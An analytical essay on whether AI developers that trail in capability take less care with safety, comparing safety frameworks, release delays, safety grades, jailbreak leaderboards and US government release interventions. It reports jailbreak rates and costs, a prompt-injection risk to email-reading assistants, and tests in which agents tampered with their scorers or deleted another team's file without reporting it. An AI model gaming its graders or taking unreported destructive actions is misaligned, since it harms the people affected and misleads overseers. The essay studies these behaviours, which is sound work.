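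On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework, for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The posts don't give the length of Astra's safety tests, so it can't be added to the series of testing times that began with GPT-4's six months.

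OpenAI may have slowed down more because of its framework than because it had become more patient. The framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed the rating. It can argue that by then it had written stricter requirements for security and monitoring, but the company itself decides when its requirements are good enough.

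The two-week pause also followed an embarrassing accident, which would make almost any company more careful for a while. Even so, OpenAI delayed work on its most advanced models when it was level with Anthropic, which is when race models predict that companies will hurry. A visible accident and an obviously dangerous ability seem to have outweighed the pressure of a close race, at least for a few weeks.

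OpenAI's caution before public releases also doesn't address a growing part of the danger, which comes from using models inside the company before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. A model that can break into other systems can do harm before customers have access to it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, so the others may do no better.

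### Rules that depend on rivals

Several developers take competition into account in their safety frameworks. The argument for doing so rests on marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds to what is already possible. If a rival has released a model that will explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, people who want those instructions can get them there, so OpenAI's model prevents little harm by refusing.

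In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

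Under the new framework, OpenAI's safety standard can move with a rival's behavior. On an invented scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, a rival that launches at 3 could allow OpenAI to drop from 8 to 4. The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it appears to, because the more dangerous the rival's model is, the less a second one adds to the overall risk. Still, some critics have exaggerated the change. Swan writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it used to stop at "medium risk". But the old limit applied to a model's score *after* safeguards, according to the GPT-4o card, and the new framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the danger.

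Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser clause. It says that if "other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", the added risk of releasing Google's model is probably low. Google treats this as one of several considerations when deciding whether a model that people could misuse is acceptable to release. The clause doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on this argument or to remain safer than the other company.

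Anthropic went furthest in giving up a promise to pause training. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

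The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay a model powerful enough to automate the work of its own research staff, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The promise lasts until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic must also match its competitors' precautions if all of them can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. It remains free to pause in any other situation.

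Anthropic's promise to delay therefore applies only when it has a significant lead, not when it is behind or narrowly ahead. Since GPT-4, even the longest lead by any company has lasted little more than three months, so the promise may seldom apply. Anthropic has a strong case that stopping alone would achieve little if reckless rivals carried on. But every developer can make the same argument, including the reckless ones, and Anthropic alone decides whether its lead is significant.

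The *AI Safety Index* concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and warned that such rules invite a race to the bottom. The institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, but the frameworks' own wording supports much of the criticism. Counting weakened promises also makes companies that promised something look worse than those that never did.

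The changes were not closely tied to falling behind. OpenAI added its clause when it was close to the front, and Anthropic dropped its commitment when Claude Opus 4.6 was within about a point of the best model. But Meta was clearly behind when it loosened its rule on critical-risk models. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify.

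Such clauses also make it harder to test whether trailing companies are less careful. If a trailing company releases a dangerous model and the leaders then relax their safeguards, researchers who compare them a few months later may find them all equally careless, even though the trailing company started it. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment likewise tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. OpenAI's requirement to announce any such change would help outsiders see who moved first, if the company complied.

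### Trailing companies that waited

Apple was far behind in AI when it announced a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024. The new Siri was supposed to find information in people's messages and email and take actions inside their apps. Apple advertised these features with that autumn's iPhones, but in March 2025 it said they would take longer than expected. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, later explained that the first design had not been reliable enough. In January 2026 Apple said it would base its next models on Google's Gemini, which suggests its own were too weak.

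Apple was therefore mainly waiting for a product that worked. Safety may also have contributed to the delay, because if Siri could read private email and send messages, an attacker could hide instructions in an email to make it pass on the owner's data. Simon Willison suspected that this was part of the reason, but Apple did not give it as one. Apple was not consistently patient. It had released AI summaries of news notifications that made up headlines, and it suspended them in January 2025 after the BBC complained.

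Amazon demonstrated a version of its assistant Alexa based on a large language model in September 2023 but did not introduce Alexa+ until February 2025. Shortly before then, Rohit Prasad, who led the company's AI work, told the Financial Times that invented answers had to be "close to zero" and that the assistant still had to become faster and more reliable. These are mostly matters of quality, but an assistant that can lock doors and control heating can also do physical harm, so making it more reliable also makes it safer. The older Alexa already set timers and switched on lights dependably, so an unreliable replacement would have annoyed millions of customers on its first day.

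Both delays are evidence against the simple claim that any company that is behind releases whatever it has. They don't show that Apple and Amazon valued safety more than their rivals did. Each would have had to replace an assistant that people already relied on, while Google could put Bard on a separate website and call it an experiment. Neither Apple nor Amazon sold its assistant mainly as a standalone product, so each could lose ground in chatbots for a year and still earn most of its usual income. The amount a company could lose from a bad launch may matter more than how far behind it is.

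Anthropic's delay in 2022 is a better example of waiting for safety. The company had trained a first version of Claude by that summer, before ChatGPT existed, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. ChatGPT's success soon showed that people wanted such a product, so Anthropic gave up an opportunity. But it is hard to say the company was trailing then. It had no public product, and by its own account Claude was ahead of the models the public could use.

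Anthropic's restraint ended once it was behind in product use. It launched Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. One reason it gave was that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The decision is consistent with pressure to catch up, but also with a reasonable view of the danger, since holding back a chatbot does less good once the public has a similar one. The launch alone doesn't show which mattered more, because either would have led to a release at about the same time.

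A later period is more informative, because Anthropic was clearly behind in model quality for much of 2025. In May of that year, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than before, including programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although the company was not certain that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Eight days before the launch, it also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued in its policy's change log that the main biological danger was misuse by large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal the model. The timing is still awkward, because Opus 4 was the first release that would have had to meet the broader standard.

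Anthropic therefore became more cautious about misuse while it was behind, but relaxed its requirements for protecting against one kind of theft. In early 2026, when it had almost caught up, it dropped its commitment to pause. By November 30, when it announced the six-week delay that Johnson reported, it was first on the Artificial Analysis index.

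## Comparing safeguards across companies in 2026

The third prediction was that trailing companies are less careful than leaders at the same date. Between July and December 2026, several organizations published comparisons of the companies' safeguards that allow a rough check. In mid-August, Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the top of Epoch AI's index, and Google, xAI and Meta were five to seven points behind. If the prediction is right, those three should do worse in the safeguard comparisons.

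### Grades for safety practices

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for employees who report problems. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

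| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Grade in December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
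| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The two leaders scored highest, as predicted. But the three trailing companies scored very differently despite having similar capability gaps. Meta was slightly further behind than xAI in August but scored twice as high. Google got the same grade as the leaders for risk assessment, the domain most closely related to caution about releases because it covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before launch.

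Several indicators have little to do with how carefully a company releases a model. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Of the five companies in the table, only xAI didn't, but that can't account for most of its low score. The institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and no procedure connecting alarming test results to launch decisions. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, so reputations may have influenced them. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed or whether the gap between 2.66 and 2.28 is meaningful.

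Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, behind two Chinese companies that had not published a safety framework. Meta's grade rose only one step, to D+, but that was enough to pass two companies because four had shared a D in December. Over roughly the same months, Meta's capability gap shrank from 20 points to about 7. This fits the idea that companies become more cautious again as they catch up, although Meta presumably planned much of the safety work when it was furthest behind.

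xAI's fall doesn't fit, because its gap was about six points at both dates. A change in the index may explain part of it. The institute added an indicator for how companies handle serious incidents, in the domain where xAI got an F, and the scandal over Grok's sexualized images had happened in January. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is hardly a change at all, since its score is 0.02 short of a C+.

### How easily the safeguards break

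Reviewers mostly judge what companies say and publish. FAR.AI, the research organization that had tested Gemini's willingness to persuade people to do harm, attacked the models directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, largely from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. They tried every attack on a few harmful requests and tested the successful ones on more.

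The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one area. Automated graders decided whether an answer helped the attacker. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had marked 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

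The researchers also estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend on random attacks before finding one that was universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
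| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For the first two models, the researchers could only estimate a minimum. If 0.3 percent of all possible random attacks worked, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The dollar figures also depend on what each company charges for its model, so the cheaper of two models with identical safeguards seems easier to break. The counts don't depend on price, and they rank the companies in the same order.

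This is the best evidence for the prediction, because FAR.AI attacked all four models in the same way and the differences are very large. However, FAR.AI did not test a Meta model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was five months old, while the other three had come out in June or July. A model may also be insecure even if FAR.AI found no jailbreak, because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one before OpenAI's reported fix.

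FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates when it describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every area. The technical report counts attacks that work in only one area, and the expert found none that worked for biology, compared with ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. xAI had named biology as its highest concern, so the company seems to have strengthened the protection it cared most about. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3.

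SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with standard jailbreaks 0.73 percent of the time, which gives a very different impression from FAR.AI's result. The two results are compatible because SpaceXAI averaged over a fixed set of attacks, while FAR.AI searched for attacks that work. An attacker needs only one that works, so FAR.AI's method better reflects the real danger. Comparing companies' own model cards can therefore hide most of the difference between their safeguards.

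Later tests of the same kind put the companies closer together. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, the chance is 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For chemical weapons, it is 5.7 percent for Neon and 1.4 percent for Astra. Google's safeguards are still weaker, but the number of attempts matters more than the choice of model. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have a 72 percent chance of getting help with biological weapons from Neon and a 44 percent chance from Astra.

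xAI's standing changed even more. F5 Labs, part of the security vendor F5, scores models on how well they resist common attacks, with higher scores being better. In July F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, the lowest of the newest flagship models, when Claude Sonnet 5 had 93.08. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a later ranking, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Some of this may come from testing Grok 4.7 at a high reasoning setting, since models that reason longer are usually harder to jailbreak. The scale may have shifted too, because Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 98.00. But a shift of five points can't explain a rise of 77. xAI was behind in model quality throughout, so a trailing company can apparently repair weak safeguards within months if it wants to.

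A model could do well on all these tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a safety index meant to correct for this. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreaks are used. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones about the same subjects, but gives more weight to the refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, for example, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only half the harmless ones would score 83, while one that got 95 percent of both right would score 95.

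A trailing company desperate for users might be tempted to refuse fewer harmful requests, so a fair comparison with the leaders has to distinguish that from refusing fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it avoids disputes over politically sensitive answers, where Musk's views would affect the result most.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models with whatever filters their developers run around them, and open-weight models without any. This is realistic, but companies often release their weights because they are behind, so a low score for their models could reflect the form of release rather than how much work went into the safeguards.

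### Agents that cheat

A model can also be unsafe when nobody is trying to misuse it. Gray Swan gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated, for instance by tampering with the program that scored them or crossing a boundary they should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method and gives many of the results.

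| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The order among them is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be measurement error.

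But Google's rank depends on which of its models is compared. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 points apart, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google ranks third of the four companies with Neon and last with Flash. Its competitive position can't explain such a difference between its own products. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Google's best, and Google may have put less work into this one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was the best public model on Epoch AI's index when it came out in July, cheats more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

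The leaders also did worse on another test. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five advanced models it tested on hacking tasks cheated at least some of the time (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The models were older and the tasks different, so these figures don't contradict Gray Swan's. But the two companies rank in the opposite order, which is a reason not to read much into which leader is ahead.

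Grok 4.7 is near the top of F5's ranking and near the bottom of Gray Swan's. Both rankings could be right, because resisting an attacker and doing honest work are different abilities. The order changes again for resisting hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, where Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. So whether trailing companies have weaker safeguards depends partly on which safeguard is being compared. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in keeping them as customers.

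### What four or five companies can show

In FAR.AI's test, the two models whose safeguards held were also the two most capable. There are six ways to pick two models out of four, so this would happen one time in six even if capability and safeguards were unrelated. A comparison of two leaders with two trailing companies therefore can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, however large the differences are. Comparing three leaders with three trailing companies could only just reach it, at one in 20.

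Rankings seem to offer more evidence. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, so the rankings for model quality and safety would match perfectly by chance one time in 120. The *AI Safety Index* puts the companies in the same order as Epoch AI's August ranking, except that Meta and xAI trade places. The identical order and the four orders that swap one pair of neighbors are all at least this close. The probability of a match this close by chance is therefore five in 120, or one in 24, which would ordinarily count as statistically significant.

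It overstates the evidence, though. Google, xAI and Meta were within two points of one another in August, which is less than the margin of error, so their order in model quality means little. The only remaining match is that Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

It would also be wrong to multiply one in six by one in ten to get one in 60, because FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute looked at the same companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI take more care for some reason unrelated to their position, every good test will detect that extra care, and ten more tests would add almost nothing about its cause. For the same reason, Gray Swan's 20 models aren't 20 independent cases.

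A small probability makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause. Even a perfect match, which is one of 120 possible orders, could occur because more money or better researchers improve both a company's models and its safeguards.

Another problem is that there are many tests to choose from. Gray Swan alone publishes 17 benchmarks. If safety had nothing to do with position, and the two leaders had an independent one-in-six chance of taking the top two places among four companies on each benchmark, the chance of this happening at least once would be 95 percent. Real benchmarks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who wants to show that trailing companies are careless will usually find a test to support it, and someone who wants to show the opposite can cite F5's ranking.

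Companies' competitive positions also match their safety grades less closely when position is measured by product use. ChatGPT was the most used chatbot through 2025, but Anthropic had the highest safety grade in both December 2025 and July 2026.

The comparisons are still useful to a hospital choosing a model or a government deciding which one to inspect, because neither needs to know why Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak. The comparisons also rule out the crudest version of the claim, that every company behind the leaders neglects safety to a similar degree. Google and xAI were behind in capability by similar amounts in the summer, but their grades were very different.

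But a comparison at one date links a company's safeguards to its current position, even though it may have built them when it was in a different one. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. They date Anthropic's safeguards to the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company was four points behind. By July 2026 Anthropic was ahead, so the comparison counted its safeguards as a leader's, although it had started building them while it was behind.

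Running the same test on each company's successive models would help to separate the two. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both intend to keep testing new releases. So far, FAR.AI has results for two versions from each of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them come from the same three weeks of testing, too short a period for any of the companies to have lost or regained a lead.

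## Other explanations for the pattern

The trailing companies differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in their owners, age, products and dealings with the government. Any of these differences could make them look careless even if being behind had no effect on them. Testing a company's successive models would show whether its safeguards weaken after it falls behind, but it would not show the cause.

### Convictions, age and money

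An owner's dislike of restrictions on AI can make a company careless, and if the company also happens to be behind, its position will look like the cause. This problem is worst for xAI, which Musk has controlled from the start. But Fortune (2025) noted that he had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation. Someone with those views should have wanted xAI to publish its tests for biological weapons promptly, whatever he thought about censorship.

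Convictions can also make a leading company careful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Anthropic has had the highest safety grade both when its models were slightly behind and when they were at the front. If its founders' beliefs make it careful in any position, its rise made the leading companies look more careful as a group, even though being ahead had not changed any company's behavior.

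Comparing a company with its own past largely removes this confound, but xAI has no past under another owner.

A company's age could also produce the pattern. A new company usually starts with a weaker model and needs time to hire safety researchers and build tests. In July the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and gave Fs only to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. These three work under very different laws, but all started in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. If grades had nothing to do with age, the chance of the three Fs going to the three youngest companies would be 1 in 84. However, nobody predicted this before seeing the grades, and all three companies also trail in model quality. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two older Chinese companies that also trail, scored only about 0.2 points higher than xAI on the four-point scale.

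Comparing companies at the same age is fairer. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was more than two years old, and xAI was about as old when it published a finished one in August 2025. But by then xAI could copy from several published frameworks, and Grok 4 was far more capable than anything Anthropic was selling in 2023. Yearly counts of safety staff since founding, for both leading and trailing start-ups, would show how much of xAI's record is explained by its youth.

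A rich company can afford both a better model and more testing, but money can't explain why Google and Meta got lower safety grades than the leaders, since both are far richer than OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, which any of the five companies could pay. Staff are harder to find at short notice, but a company can move people from other teams. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company did this to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5. xAI's AI safety team had only three people for most of 2025, so moving three more onto it would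 have doubled its size.

Money also isn't always a confound. If a company loses customers because its model is behind and then cuts its testing budget, the cut is an effect of falling behind. Adjusting for revenue would then remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. The share of staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety for each release would be a more useful measure than its total wealth.

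### Products and customers

Companies with equally good safeguards can have very different reputations if one has more users or its model's answers are more public. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations and has 10,000 conversations a day, this will happen about once every 100 days, and perhaps nobody will notice. With 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day and reach the news. Google, Meta and xAI can all release a model to an enormous existing audience, and Grok's replies on X are public, so their failures are easier to see than those of a model that mostly answers programmers in private.

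This weakens the AI Overviews case most, because a search engine's errors reach people who never chose to try a chatbot. Comparing failure rates would solve the problem if companies counted the same kinds of failure. Tests that attack every model in the same way, like FAR.AI's, avoid it. A large audience may also make a company more careful, as Google said of itself before ChatGPT, so the overall effect of a large audience could be to increase or decrease caution.

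Another possible explanation is the type of customer. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a bank that builds a service on a model will pay for one that behaves predictably. Caution would then bring in revenue that pays for better models, which would put the careful company ahead. This explanation applies most to the contrast between Anthropic and xAI, whose managers saw Grok's downloads rise during a scandal.

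But business customers don't reward every precaution. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI advertises the opposite policy in its Grok 4.5 card, promising never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with them.

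xAI's own change of market provides a small test. Axios reported that the company pitched Grok 4.5 as a tool for coding and other work more than as a consumer chatbot. If selling to businesses makes a company careful, this release should have gone better than Grok 4, and in one respect it did, since the model card came out much sooner. But Grok 4.5 was still easy to jailbreak, and California's disclosure law had also come into force between the two launches. A cleaner test would compare the consumer and business versions of one company's model at the same date. Any difference in safeguards between them could not come from the company's position.

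### How Washington slowed the leaders

Law and government pressure hardly affect the evidence from 2023 to 2025, when US companies faced few binding rules on releases, but they are a serious problem for comparisons made in 2026. If the government slows down only the most capable models, trailing companies will look hastier than leaders, even if all of them would have launched at the same speed without government intervention.

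On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft said 90 days. Government checking depends directly on capability under this order, because the review covers only models that meet a classified benchmark, which the National Security Agency and two other agencies were to build.

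Two interventions followed before the system was ready, as AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) makes clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic withdraws both for everyone |
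| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organizations; the government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| July 8 | SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public |

The numbers of organizations come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new launches of frontier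 models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with the report could check the claim about weaker models.

GPT-5.6 was the first model that the government asked an American company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A White House official later told Axios that no permission was required and that companies alone decide when to release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disagrees and argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on the day of the preview that the company had been planning an open launch. The 13 days of limited access therefore reflect the government's caution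 more than OpenAI's.

That week, xAI gave Grok 4.5 to any developer who wanted it, while both leaders had just gone through a restricted release. But OpenAI would have skipped the restricted stage too if the government hadn't requested it, so the contrast is weaker support than it appears for the prediction that trailing companies are less careful than leaders at the same date.

Grok 4.5 was also not obviously much less dangerous than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build exploits for known software flaws, SpaceXAI reports 80.4 percent for Grok 4.5 without its usual safeguards, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 83.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI took its rivals' figures from their own system cards, so the test conditions may have differed, and the models may be further apart on harder attacks. Still, a gap of about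 three points is small to justify such different treatment. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed agreements in May that allow government testing before release. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 mentions no such test, though one may have taken place.

Outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4.5 fell below the government's threshold, because the benchmark is classified. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders still didn't know in October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the order against Anthropic followed no formal test and suggests that it may have reflected the administration's dislike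 of the company. If so, Anthropic was slowed for reasons unrelated to its lead. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this explanation less likely, though it was a request rather than an order.

Some of the leaders' caution came before these interventions. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff and widened its filters by June 9, and it says that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5. The government may have influenced these steps too, because Anthropic had been working with officials on the coming order since about April. Launch plans from before the government first contacted a company would show what the company chose itself and what it accepted from the government. Until such records are public, researchers should exclude access limits from June 2026 onward when comparing leaders with trailing companies.

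### Carelessness as a cause of falling behind

Being careless about safety might also make a company fall behind. If safety researchers leave in frustration, and other talented people follow, the next model will probably be worse. A researcher who looked only at the end result would see a careless company that was behind, and might wrongly conclude that falling behind had made it careless.

xAI is the most likely example, since former employees tied some of its departures to safety. The dates don't fit very well, however. xAI was clearly behind again in model quality by November 2025, before three leaders with safety duties announced in December that they were leaving and before two co-founders left in February. Monthly records of who left, and why, would settle the order. OpenAI is a counterexample, because the people who founded Anthropic had left it by 2021, and it still led the field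 in 2023.

Google fell behind in chatbot use partly because it had been so careful, and it lost two of LaMDA's creators after refusing to release their work. Its standards before ChatGPT were therefore unusually high, and they might have fallen towards those of other companies even if no rival had appeared. This doesn't explain why they fell within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but a simple comparison of Google before and after the release probably overstates the effect of falling behind.

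### A before-and-after comparison with a leader

Testing may also have become shorter at all companies, because of automation, more frequent releases or a general loss of caution. This is plausible because OpenAI's reported testing times fell sharply while it was at or near the front. Such a trend could explain any case in which a company looks worse than it used to. Checking what happened at a leading company over the same months would help test for this.

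In an invented example, a company tests its models for 20 weeks, then falls behind and tests for only 6. The example includes two versions of the leading company's figures.

| All figures invented | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that fell behind | 20 weeks | 6 weeks | −14 |
| Leader, version A | 24 weeks | 10 weeks | −14 |
| Leader, version B | 24 weeks | 20 weeks | −4 |

The estimated effect is the change at the company that fell behind minus the change at the leader. In version A that is −14 − (−14) = 0, so falling behind explains none of the drop. In version B it is −14 − (−4) = −10, so falling behind shortened testing by an estimated 10 weeks. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Fixed differences between the companies cancel out, so a more cautious owner or a richer parent at the leader doesn't distort the estimate, provided that the difference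 was the same before and after.

The main assumption is that both companies' testing would have changed by the same number of weeks if neither had fallen behind. The estimated effect of falling behind depends on this assumption. In version A, the leader cut its testing by 58 percent and the other company by 70 percent. If both would otherwise have cut testing by the same percentage, the company that fell behind should have ended at 8.3 weeks instead of 6, and falling behind would explain a little over 2 weeks of its cut. Figures for several earlier releases would help to choose between the two assumptions by showing whether the companies' testing times had been changing by similar numbers of weeks or by similar percentages.

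The method also works only if the leader doesn't react to its rival. Suppose that automation takes 4 weeks off everyone's testing and that falling behind takes off another 10. If the leader then copies its rival and cuts 10 weeks too, both companies' testing shrinks by 14 weeks, as in version A, and the estimate is zero although the true effect is 10 weeks. This may be the method's worst weakness here, since some developers state in their frameworks that they take rivals' safeguards into account.

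Finally, the comparison assumes that nothing else changed at only one of the companies. If a government review accounted for 2 of the leader's 20 weeks of testing in version B, the leader would have cut its testing by 6 weeks without the review, instead of 4. The estimate would then shrink from 10 weeks to 8. A new chief executive or an embarrassing accident at one company would also distort the estimate.

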